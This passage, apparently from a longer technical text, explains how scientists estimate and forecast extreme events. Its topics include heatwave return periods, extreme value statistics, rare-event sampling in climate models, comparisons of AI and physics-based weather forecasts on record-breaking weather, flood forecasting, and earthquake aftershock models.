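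They then tried two other fits. In the first, they still left out the 2021 value but rejected every curve whose maximum lay below it. The remaining curves fit the earlier years noticeably worse and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years. In the second, they included 2021 as an ordinary data point and got a return period of about 1,000 years, with a lower limit of 100. They chose the 1,000-year estimate but found none of the three methods fully satisfying.

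It is hard to decide whether to include the event that prompted a study. Including it can make such events look too common, because nobody would have studied that region that year without the heat. Leaving it out discards the most informative value in the record. Philip and colleagues also considered how often such an event should occur anywhere on land. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so it could have struck any of roughly 60 areas of that size. If each area has a 1,000-year heatwave independently of the others, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years. Someone who studies record-breaking heatwaves wherever they happen should therefore expect to find events that look nearly impossible locally.

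Other estimates for 2021 differ even more. The simulation by Lucarini and colleagues gave return periods from decades to centuries, depending on the place. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, cite a large set of climate simulations in which temperatures that far above average occurred about once in 100,000 years. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because they refer to different things: a week's departure from the seasonal normal at one point, the hottest day over a region, and a departure of more than 4.5 standard deviations. A return period can therefore mislead if it is quoted without the definition of the event.

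### Remedies for impossible temperatures

Individual weather stations show the same problem as the regional average. Clarkson and colleagues fitted distributions to the yearly maximum temperatures at 140 stations in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia, after adjusting for global warming. At 41% of the stations, the 2021 temperature was above the highest value possible under the fitted distribution. Without the adjustment, the share was 48%, so the rise in average temperature explains little of the failure.

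One remedy is to use more of each station's data. Clarkson and colleagues used the hottest 2.5% of days, which gave 419 to 639 values per station instead of 71 yearly maxima. The generalized Pareto fit gave a finite return period for the heatwave at every station, the longest being 559 years. However, the return period was above 10 years at only 8% of stations, which seems too few for a heatwave that broke records across the region. They also tried a model in which the scale parameter varies randomly from year to year, to represent unmeasured influences. Of the 20 highest estimates of the scale, 17 came from 2021. This model describes how unusual 2021 was, but they included that year in the fit, and the model cannot forecast the extremes of a particular coming year.

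A second remedy is to borrow data from neighbouring stations. A town that escaped the worst heatwave of the past century may lie near one that did not, and both have much the same climate. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 438 stations in the northwestern United States, using temperatures up to 2020. They started with a separate fit for each station and added information step by step:

| What the model uses | Stations where 2021 exceeded the fitted maximum |
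|---|---|
| Each station alone, with greenhouse gases | 38% |
| The same, with drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28% |
| Also assumes that nearby stations have similar climates | 10.3% |
| Also allows for one heatwave hitting many stations at once | 3.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the spatial information, but urban growth also mattered. Without urban growth, the share in the full model was 9.4%. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) extended the idea to 7,992 stations worldwide. The study held back 1,545 extreme measurements and checked whether models fitted to the remaining data treated them as possible. Modern spatial methods explained 69.5% more of the "impossible" temperatures than the traditional station-by-station method.

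These results are encouraging, but counting stations above their estimated maximum is a lenient test. A model with no maximum would pass even if its probabilities were badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues also used the drought index for the whole summer of 2021, which the heatwave may have raised and which a forecaster in May 2021 could not have known.

Scientists can calculate a maximum temperature from physics, without using the temperature record. When air near the ground gets hot enough, it becomes lighter than the air above and rises, and cooler air replaces it. *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures* (Nicolas and Hotz, 2026) derives a limit from this. Rising dry air cools by about 9.8°C per kilometre, so the surface temperature should not exceed the temperature about 5 to 6 km up plus 9.8°C for each kilometre in between. If the air 5.8 km above a coastal town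 is at −8°C, the limit is about 49°C. Yi Zhang and William Boos had earlier calculated a higher limit because they assumed that cloud formation would start this exchange of air.

*Integration of physical bound constraints to alleviate shortcomings of statistical models* reports that physical limits on temperature in the middle latitudes lie 3–8°C above the maxima from statistical fits. The paper's method forces the fitted curve to end at the physical limit. In a large set of climate simulations, this reduced the underestimation of extreme heat without worsening the fit to ordinary yearly maxima. However, Nicolas and Hotz found many real temperature profiles above their estimate of the physical limit, including one near Elko, Nevada, that exceeded it by about 4°C. These cases occur over dry land, where a thin layer of air next to the ground can be much hotter than the air just above it.

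### Power laws, black swans and dragon kings

Heat probably has a physical limit near the highest temperatures already recorded, but many other hazards have no practical limit. When the shape ξ is positive, the chance of exceeding a large size x is roughly proportional to x^(−a), where a = 1/ξ. A shape of 0.3 gives a = 3.3, so each doubling of size makes an event about ten times rarer. With a = 1, each doubling only halves the frequency. Cascades, in which each small failure can set off others, can produce such power laws.

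The exponent a determines how much we can learn from a record of past events. The largest event in a record grows roughly as the length of the record to the power 1/a. If a is 3.3, a record ten times as long has a largest event about twice as big. If a is 1, the largest event is about ten times as big, so the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst one to come. The variance is infinite when a is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when a is 1 or less. With an infinite mean, the average loss from past disasters keeps jumping upward as larger disasters occur.

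Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, made such events famous as "black swans" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He uses the term for high-impact events that past data gave no convincing reason to expect. His best-known example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. After 1,000 days, the 3/n rule would put the turkey's daily risk of being killed below 0.3%, but the rule assumes that the risk is the same every day, and the farmer kills the turkey for Thanksgiving. Taleb mostly advises limiting the damage from such events rather than relying on predicting them.

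Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and earthquakes, argues that many extremes are more predictable than this. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he calls events "dragon-kings" if they are even larger than the power law for smaller events would suggest. His six examples are city sizes, the sounds of materials as they break, turbulence, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes. He believes that dragon-kings arise through a mechanism of their own, often near a tipping point, and that this mechanism may produce warning signs.

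The disagreement is about whether the largest events belong to the same population as the small ones. According to *Prediction* (2010), if one power law covers all sizes, a great event differs from a small one only in having grown larger, so nothing distinguishes it at the start. If a separate mechanism produces the great events, a forecaster could look for signs of it. The first claim is too strong, because events from a single distribution can still have precursors. For example, a bell curve covers both mild and severe heat, yet severe heat often follows an unusually hot day.

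It is also hard to show that an event lies outside the power law. Suppose 1,000 events exceed some size and the exponent a is 1. The expected number of events more than 10,000 times that size is 0.1, so about one such record in ten would contain one by chance. A researcher who looks through many records will find apparent outliers even if every record follows a power law.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) supports the method with successful financial predictions, including warnings before the 2006 peak of US house prices and before large falls in Chinese shares. To judge the method, a reader would also need to know how many warnings were false and how many crashes came without a warning.

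The 2021 heatwave raises the same question about separate populations. Philip and colleagues write that it may have been a very unlikely event within the ordinary distribution, or that feedbacks may have amplified the heat in a way not seen in earlier heatwaves. Zhang and colleagues mention one piece of evidence for the second explanation, which is that when other researchers added the 2021 temperatures to their station records, the GEV distribution no longer fitted well at many stations.

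The weather itself points more towards bad luck. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) reviews the causes: a strong ridge of high pressure, heat released by a storm over the Pacific, nearly the strongest sun of the year, and sinking air that kept the cool sea air away. Earlier heatwaves had similar causes, though several of the causes were exceptionally strong this time. An unusual combination of familiar causes could explain the heat, but a single event cannot rule out a new mechanism.

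### Simulating events that are missing from the record

A climate model can supply many more years of weather than instruments have recorded. Thompson et al. (2017) used simulated weather to study whether England's record winter rain of 2013–14, which flooded the Thames valley, could have been anticipated. They called their method UNSEEN, for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles". They pooled runs that the Met Office, the UK's weather service, had made to forecast several years ahead. Each run began from observed conditions and drifted away from the others as small differences grew, so each simulated a different winter that could have happened in the present climate.

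This gave about a hundred times as much data as the observations, according to the Met Office's *Predicting extreme weather*. In south-east England, the chance of breaking the monthly rainfall record was 7% in any winter. Across several regions of England and Wales, the chance of breaking at least one regional record was 34%. A flood planner using only the observations would have had no example of such rain, although it was fairly likely to fall somewhere within a few years.

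Pooling requires more runs for rarer events. If N independent runs each have a probability p of producing the event, the relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(Np). To estimate the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event to within 10%, the runs must contain about 100 examples of it. That takes about a million runs, and the roughly 999,900 without the event add little information beyond its absence.

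In ensemble boosting, researchers choose a severe event in an existing simulation, go back to shortly before it, and restart the model many times with tiny changes. Some runs turn out worse than the original, which shows how bad an event could get with relatively little computing. The method does not directly give a probability, because the researchers picked the starting points for being dangerous. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* that recent versions can estimate probabilities by adding a method from rare-event sampling.

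### Copying the promising runs

Rare-event sampling uses importance sampling, which makes the event common in the simulations and then corrects the estimate to account for this. A computer might start with 1,000 simulations of a summer. After one simulated week, it keeps only the hottest tenth and makes ten copies of each, changing each copy slightly so that they develop differently. After four such rounds there are still 1,000 runs, but each represents only 1/10,000 as much probability as a run did at the start. If half of them end in an extreme heatwave, the estimated probability is 0.5 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 20,000. Plain sampling would need an average of 20,000 runs to produce one such heatwave.

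*Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) was the first paper to apply such an algorithm to extremes in a climate model. At regular intervals, the algorithm copies or removes runs according to recent temperatures in Europe, which is a smoother rule than keeping the top tenth. The finished runs then appear in proportion to e^(kH) times their natural frequency, where H is the excess heat added up over the run and k sets how strongly the algorithm selects for heat. To recover the event's natural probability, the researchers weight each run in proportion to e^(−kH) and add up the weights of the runs in which the event occurred.

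The study used PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, to examine average heat over a 90-day period in western Europe. An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained one season that was more than 2°C above normal. The algorithm produced several hundred such seasons with a fraction of the computing. With roughly the same amount of computing as the 1,000-year run, it estimated return periods of a million years or more. The two methods agreed for return periods between 10 and 300 years, where both had enough data. For longer return periods, the ordinary run was too short to check the algorithm's estimates.

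The algorithm works well for hot seasons because a summer that has been hot so far has a good chance of ending hot on average. It does much worse for a single hot week. The temperature three weeks earlier is a poor predictor of that week's temperature, so the algorithm copies the wrong runs. In tests by Lancelin and colleagues, the standard algorithm stopped finding hotter events at return periods of about 100 years. Its curve flattened there, which a user could easily have mistaken for a physical upper limit on heat.

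Lancelin and colleagues used a forecast instead of the current temperature to choose which runs to copy. They trained an AI weather model on 100 years of weather simulated by PlaSim, then used it to forecast how each run would develop up to the target week. The algorithm copied the runs with the most dangerous forecasts. The AI model only helped decide which runs got more computing time. PlaSim, which solves physical equations, still produced all the weather, and the weights corrected for the copying.

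PlaSim takes little enough computing time that the researchers could check the results against 50,000 ordinary runs. With only 400 runs, the new method gave accurate return periods for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest up to 50,000 years, while ordinary sampling with as many runs was accurate up to about 50 years. The method produced examples of 10,000-year events more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary sampling. The gain in the precision of the probabilities was smaller for France, where it peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. The researchers think this fall is probably a sampling error.

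In the same comparison, extreme value theory fitted to 400 yearly values gave ranges that included the right answer, but they were up to four times as wide for return periods of around 10,000 years. It also didn't show what weather leads to such heat. Running the AI model by itself 50,000 times gave wrong return periods even for events that happen every decade or so. So a model can be good enough to rank the runs but not to estimate how often the event happens.

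Other researchers do sample directly from AI models. Liu et al. trained a neural network on 36 years of simulated temperatures and built in information about how extremes at different places occur together. The network generated temperatures more extreme than any in its training data, and its results stayed close to 660 years of held-back simulation up to return periods of several centuries. A version without that information increasingly overestimated the extremes beyond return periods of 120 years. *Extreme heatwave sampling and prediction with analog Markov chain* (2023) uses a simpler generator, which builds new weather sequences by jumping between similar days in an existing simulation. For heatwaves with return periods of up to 7,000 years, it gave narrower uncertainty ranges than a GEV fit.

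Even a fast AI model can be too slow for plain sampling of the rarest events. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) used an AI emulator, which imitates a climate model with less computation, and needed about ten million samples for reliable reference values. The rarest hot event it studied had a probability of about 1 in 72,000. Only two of 16 attempts with fewer plain samples produced the event, once each. The paper's method steers the samples towards the event as the emulator generates them and corrects the probabilities afterwards, much as Ragone and colleagues did for whole summers.

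### What a simulation inherits from its model

More runs reduce the sampling error but not the model's own errors. Lancelin and colleagues showed that their 400 runs reproduce the statistics of PlaSim, but they say they did not test whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves are realistic. An emulator adds another source of error, because it can misrepresent the climate model, which can itself misrepresent the climate.

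Small model errors can cause large errors in estimates of how often extreme events happen. Judging by the effect of the 1.2°C of warming that Lucarini and colleagues added to their simulation, a model that runs 1.2°C too cool would underestimate how often a week as hot as the worst of 2021 occurs near Vancouver by a factor of about six. Running the model more times would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not correct the bias.

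Researchers can screen models against observations before using them. Philip and colleagues compared each model's seasonal cycle, its map of typical extremes, and the scale and shape of its yearly maxima with observations. Of three models from one project designed for this kind of study, only one passed. Passing shows only that a model can reproduce the kind of heat already on record. To estimate the frequency of a 10,000-year heatwave correctly, the model must also represent the processes that matter at that extreme, such as drying soil. No existing record is long enough to check that estimate directly.

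## Forecasting a particular storm, heatwave or flood

A base rate gives the chance of a 40°C day in an average July. To forecast whether next Tuesday will reach 40°C, a forecaster also needs the present state of the atmosphere. Forecasters usually estimate that state, run an ensemble of simulations from it, count the runs that reach 40°C, and correct the count using the record of past forecasts.

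### From observations to a probability

To estimate the present state of the atmosphere, forecasting centres start with what they predicted for the current time a few hours earlier and adjust it towards new observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. Suppose the earlier forecast puts a town at 20°C with a typical error of 2°C, while a thermometer reads 23°C with a typical error of 1°C. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error, which gives 22.4°C. Real systems do this for millions of numbers at once. AI weather models generally start from states that physics-based models helped to estimate, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, so forecasters still need physics-based models.

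The estimate is still slightly wrong, so forecasters run an ensemble of forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses an ensemble of 50. If the temperature passes 40°C on Tuesday in 10 of them, the raw probability is 20%.

Raw counts of runs that pass a threshold usually need correcting. Suppose the threshold is 39°C and the 50 runs average 36°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. None of them reaches 39°C. But past forecasts for this town were 0.8°C too cool on average, and their typical error was 1.5°C after correcting for that bias. A bell curve centred on 36.8°C with a standard deviation of 1.5°C gives a 7% chance of passing 39°C.

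In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) applied a correction of this kind to the European ensemble. They fitted it to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, separately for each place and lead time, and tested it on 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was higher than any from 1979 to 2017 for that place, month and time of day. Three days ahead, records happened 48% more often than the raw ensemble's probabilities implied, and 28% less often than the corrected probabilities implied. A correction learned mostly from ordinary days can therefore go too far for extremes, even when it improves the forecasts overall, as this one did.

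### Why 50 runs say little about a 1% chance

Suppose a destructive storm has a true chance of 1%, and the raw forecast is the share of 50 independent runs that contain it. The probability that no run contains the storm is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, and the forecast is then 0%. There is a 31% chance that exactly one run contains it, which gives a forecast of 2%, and a 9% chance that two or more do, which gives 4% or higher. The raw forecast can never be 1%, because each run counts for 2%.

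If none of a forecaster's 50 runs contains the storm, the forecaster can conclude from the 3/n rule only that its chance is probably below 6%. If one run does, the chance could plausibly be from 0.05% to 11%. For a dam operator who would act on a 1% risk, whether the storm appears in one run or none is mostly luck.

With 1,000 runs, about 10 would contain the storm, and the forecast probability would usually fall between 0.4% and 1.6%. AI weather models are fast enough to produce ensembles of this size. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that produces a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one specialised chip. Many chips run in parallel, and the forecasts differ because they come from four separately trained versions of the network and each run uses different random numbers.

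As with the climate simulations, extra runs cannot correct a fault that all of them share. On July 19, 2022, London was hotter than in any of the European ensemble's runs from either 36 or 12 hours before. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of that year's record temperatures over land, depending on the lead time, were above every run. Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records this way, because records are unusually high outcomes. But two AI ensembles of 56 and 64 runs missed only 9–21% of the same records, and the corrected European ensemble missed 9–16% with just 51 runs. The raw ensemble's main problem was therefore that its runs were too cool and too similar, and adding more of the same kind would have helped only a little.

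### Where AI models do better and worse

AI weather models are now at least competitive with physics-based ones for most kinds of extreme weather. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. AI models were mostly better at forecasting extreme temperatures, the tracks of tropical cyclones and the positions of large weather systems. Physics-based models tended to be better at forecasting an event's intensity, and the results for heavy rain were mixed.

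In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains, and temperatures fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models forecast the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models in regular use, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models smoothed out the sharp drop in temperature.

This smoothing comes partly from the way many AI models are trained. They learn to minimize their average squared error, and the forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 50 m/s or to pass by and leave winds of 10 m/s. The best forecast by this measure is 30 m/s, which is 20 m/s off in either case. A single run of a physics-based model would show either the hit or the miss.

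The training data also contribute to AI models' underestimates of cyclone intensity. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with a grid spacing of about 31 km, which shows tropical cyclones as weaker than they were. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) blame biases in such data for the underestimates. One remedy is to correct the forecast afterwards. The European Centre (ECMWF) trained a second network to predict the errors in its AI model's cyclone forecasts. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that the corrected forecasts for storms in 2025 were about as accurate as those of leading systems.

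### A storm stronger than any in the training data

These comparisons mostly concern extremes that resemble something in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens with extremes that don't in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed strong storms from ERA5 training data for 1979 to 2015 and retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little compute to train.

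The researchers trained one version on all the data and a second only on times when the pressure at sea level stayed above 988 hPa everywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. This cut the data by a quarter, so they trained a control version on data with a quarter removed at random but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were Category 5 by ERA5's standards, with central pressure below 970 hPa.

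The full version and the control forecast the storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a storm that was already strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A forecaster using this version would have expected a moderate Category 3 cyclone and had no sign that anything was wrong. It forecast ordinary weather and weaker cyclones as well as the other versions did, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

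The training data for this version still included winter storms outside the tropics with pressures just as low. These did not help, probably because they get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour. Strong tropical cyclones did help, even when they came from another ocean. Two further versions were trained, one without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and the other without those from the North Atlantic. Both forecast that Category 5 storms in the region they had not been trained on would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version.

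Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way. However, the researchers tested only FourCastNet, and only on cyclones. Other extremes may be easier to learn from milder examples.

### Record-breaking weather in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in real forecasts. They divided the land into quarter-degree cells and found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each cell for each calendar month over the years 1979 to 2017. They counted a value in 2020 as a record if it went beyond these extremes. ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for that year. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring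 cells and on several days.

The researchers compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a single high-resolution run of the European Centre's physics-based model. Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did not beat it on temperature. For all three kinds of records, HRES was better at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

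The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physics-based models have no such cap, because their equations apply equally above and below the old record. The results for 2018 were similar.

This is good evidence against relying on a single forecast from any of these three models when a record is possible. It is weaker evidence that AI models cannot forecast beyond their training data. All three are built to forecast the mean, and even a perfect forecast of the mean looks bad on days chosen because they turned out extreme. If a forecast is correctly centred on 35°C, it is 4°C too low on days that reach 39°C and 6°C too low on days that reach 41°C, so the error grows with the margin even though the model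 has no fault. This selection effect is part of the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed it with a second test that used only cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Zhang and colleagues judged each model mainly against the data it was built around, which was ERA5 for the AI models and the European Centre's own starting states for HRES. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for two-day forecasts on a coarser grid, checking every model against the same data. On heat and cold records, all three AI models beat HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES beat all three when checked against its own starting states. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors in both cases, so that part of the original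 finding depends less on the choice of data.

The three models are also an "older generation", according to the weather researcher Leonardo Olivetti, who points to newer models that forecast a range of outcomes (quoted in Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

### What newer AI ensembles change

So far, AI ensembles have done better with records than Zhang and colleagues expected. They had expected similar trouble because the ensembles learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's AI ensembles with the European ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 21% and 24% better. At 5,778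 weather stations, the improvement was 7–19%. The advantage mostly disappeared when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, but the stations are a more independent check.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on temperatures well beyond the old records. In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the European ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. One standard deviation is the usual year-to-year variation in that month's highest temperature. The larger gain is not strong evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 observations in the whole year were that extreme, and the gain came mainly from giving lower probabilities on days when no such heat occurred. On the few days when it did occur, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the European one.

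The results for cold are more persuasive, because all four AI ensembles did better on the most extreme cold that occurred. For wind, one was worse than the European ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme records at long lead times. Both studies cover a single year. They show that AI ensembles can give useful probabilities for record temperatures, but do not settle how well the models would handle weather unlike anything in their training data.

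### Dubai and the hurricanes of 2026

In April 2024 Dubai received about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the data used to train AI weather models. GraphCast and the European Centre's AI model still forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which Sun and others attribute this to similar storms from other regions in the training data. This matches the cyclone experiment, in which strong storms from one ocean helped with forecasts in another.

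Google DeepMind's cyclone model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, was trained on observations of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones as well as global weather data, so it could learn how strong storms really were instead of relying on ERA5's weakened versions. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model gained more than a day of lead time in forecasting the track, intensity and wind structure of storms in 2023 and 2024, so its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day ones. It uses grid cells 28 km across, although researchers had long thought that intensity forecasts needed much smaller ones. The developers do not yet fully understand why it works.

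DeepMind's model has done just as well in live use. In 2025 it helped the US National Hurricane Center forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa before the storm reached Jamaica. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to early September 2026, the model forecast storm tracks better than every other public model and better than the center's official forecasts, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly showed it heading for the western Florida Panhandle from the start. A single storm is weak evidence, but two seasons of better tracks are unlikely to be luck.

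These successes are consistent with AI models' failures on record-breaking events. A hurricane can be exceptional for Jamaica and still resemble storms from other places in the model's training data. DeepMind's model also produces an ensemble, so it can show a small chance of rapid strengthening that a forecast of the mean would hide. Neither advantage guarantees a good forecast of a cyclone stronger than any on record. The FourCastNet experiment is still the most direct evidence about such storms, and it is a reason to keep running physics-based models alongside the AI ones.

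### From rain to floods

To forecast a river flood, hydrologists add a second model that calculates river flow from rainfall. It estimates how much water the soil absorbs, how quickly the rest reaches the river and how long the flood wave takes to travel downstream. On a large river, much of the water has already fallen by the time it threatens a city, so upstream gauges can give days of notice.

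Hydrologists usually tune a flood model to a long record of each river's flow, but many rivers have no such record. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (2024), Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google trained one neural network on thousands of rivers with gauges and tested it on rivers they had left out. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as same-day estimates from the European Union's global flood system, or more so. It predicted five-year floods with similar or better accuracy than the older system achieved for one-year floods. Five-year floods are still fairly common, so the results are much weaker evidence of how well the network would predict a 500-year flood.

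Flood forecasts also depend on rain forecasts, where AI models have the same problem with intensity. In July 2021, hourly rainfall in Henan broke China's national record. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted the rain's location better than HRES a few days ahead, but underestimated the total even when the forecast started as the event began.

Combining the two kinds of model can work better, because each is used for its strength: the AI model for large-scale weather and the physics-based model for regional detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to supply the large-scale weather at the edges of a detailed physics-based model of the region. The combination gave useful forecasts up to 8.5 days ahead of where more than 400 mm of rain would fall, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model supplied the large-scale weather.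 This result comes from a single event.

Flash floods leave much less time. In a small, steep valley, rain can reach the stream within an hour, so there is no slow flood wave to track from upstream. The forecast also has to get the location of the rain right. If the heaviest rain falls 30 km from where the model put it, a river that drains half a country still carries much the same amount of water, but a valley 5 km wide may get almost nothing instead of 200 mm, or the reverse. Such rain often comes from thunderstorms, whose details become unpredictable within hours.

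Forecasters can therefore often say a day ahead that a region is at risk, but they may not be able to say which valley the storm will hit until radar shows it forming. AI may improve these last-minute forecasts. In several cases of heavy rain in Taiwan, an AI model built to forecast the next few hours did better than a physics-based one. People in the valley may still have less than an hour to leave, which is why warnings mattered so much before the floods in Valencia in 2024 and Texas in 2025.

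## Forecasting earthquakes, landslides and eruptions

Nobody can measure the stress along a fault 10 km underground the way weather forecasters measure the air in which a storm will form. Without that starting state for a model, seismologists forecast mainly from the record of recent earthquakes. Creeping hillsides and glaciers are easier to forecast because instruments can measure their speed, and a geologist can sometimes predict the week in which one will collapse.

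### How one earthquake raises the chance of others

The Gutenberg–Richter law describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as their size increases:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 in most places. With b = 1, a region that has 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more should have about ten of magnitude 5 or more and one of magnitude 6 or more. Each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the number of earthquakes follows a power law in energy. Geller and colleagues show that the relation held worldwide from 1977 to 1996, except at the largest magnitudes, where the numbers fall off faster.

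Aftershocks also follow a regular pattern, which Fusakichi Omori described in 1894. In the modern version of his law, the number of aftershocks per day, t days after a large earthquake, is K/(t + c)^p. K depends on the size of the earthquake, c is a small fraction of a day, and p is close to 1. A sequence with 100 aftershocks on the first day therefore has about ten on the tenth day and one on the hundredth.

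Omori's law assumes one main shock and a set of aftershocks. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, drops this distinction. Every earthquake can trigger others, and those can trigger more:

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The sum runs over all earlier earthquakes in the record, with magnitudes mᵢ and times tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the record, α sets how much more a large earthquake triggers than a small one, and μ is the background rate of earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. If each earthquake directly triggers 0.8 others on average, it leads to a total of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 4 later earthquakes on average. The magnitude of each new earthquake follows the Gutenberg–Richter law regardless of what triggered it, so a small earthquake occasionally triggers a larger one. Seismologists can identify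 the small one as a foreshock only after the larger one has happened.

Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024), in *EarthquakeNPP*, report that government agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted the ETAS model for their forecasts. They also list its known flaws. In the model an earthquake can only make others more likely, although a real one also releases stress and can make some less likely. The usual version spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, while real aftershocks tend to line up along faults.

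### Fifty times more likely and still improbable

Suppose a region has an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more once every 200 years on average. The chance of one in an ordinary week is then 1 in 10,400, or about 0.01%.

Now an earthquake of magnitude 6 strikes. As after other earthquakes, there is about a 5% chance of a larger one nearby within a week. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, only a tenth of these larger earthquakes reach magnitude 7:

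5% × 1/10 = 0.5%

The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the next week is now about 50 times its normal value, but it is still only 1 in 200.

The increase also fades quickly. With p = 1 and c = 0.05 days in Omori's law, the second week has 14% as many aftershocks as the first. If no large earthquake has struck by the end of the first week, the extra chance of one in the second is about 0.07%, still seven times the ordinary level. A mayor who receives this forecast might reasonably check the emergency generators, but could hardly justify evacuating the city.

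### The sandpile and the case against prediction

The cascade model of earthquakes resembles a well-known model in physics. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a simulated sandpile in which grains drop one at a time onto random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that fall off the edge of the grid are lost.

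At first most grains settle. After many more, the pile reaches a state in which the next grain, though no different from the others, may move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid. Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law. Bak and colleagues called this self-organized criticality because the pile reaches the edge of instability without anyone adjusting it.

Geller and colleagues argued in 1997 that the Earth's crust is in a similar state, and described this view as the consensus of a meeting in London the year before. They wrote that large earthquakes could be predictable only if each arose from some special physical state, and that this seems unlikely because the Gutenberg–Richter law holds over a huge range of earthquake sizes.

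They also pointed out that researchers had reported thousands of precursors, nearly always after the earthquake, and that the reported signs differed from one earthquake to the next. A group of prediction researchers once published criteria for a valid precursor, such as a precise definition of the anomaly and detection at more than one station, and invited nominations. None of the 31 nominations they received fully met the criteria. Kagan (1997) likewise concluded in *Are Earthquakes Predictable?* that the search for precursors that reveal the size of a coming earthquake had been fruitless.

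Geller and colleagues were sceptical even of the Chinese forecast credited with saving lives in the 1975 Haicheng earthquake. Early accounts reported very few deaths, but an official Chinese publication in 1988 gave 1,328. Small earthquakes that residents could feel had begun more than a day before the main one, so some people may have left their homes without any official prediction.

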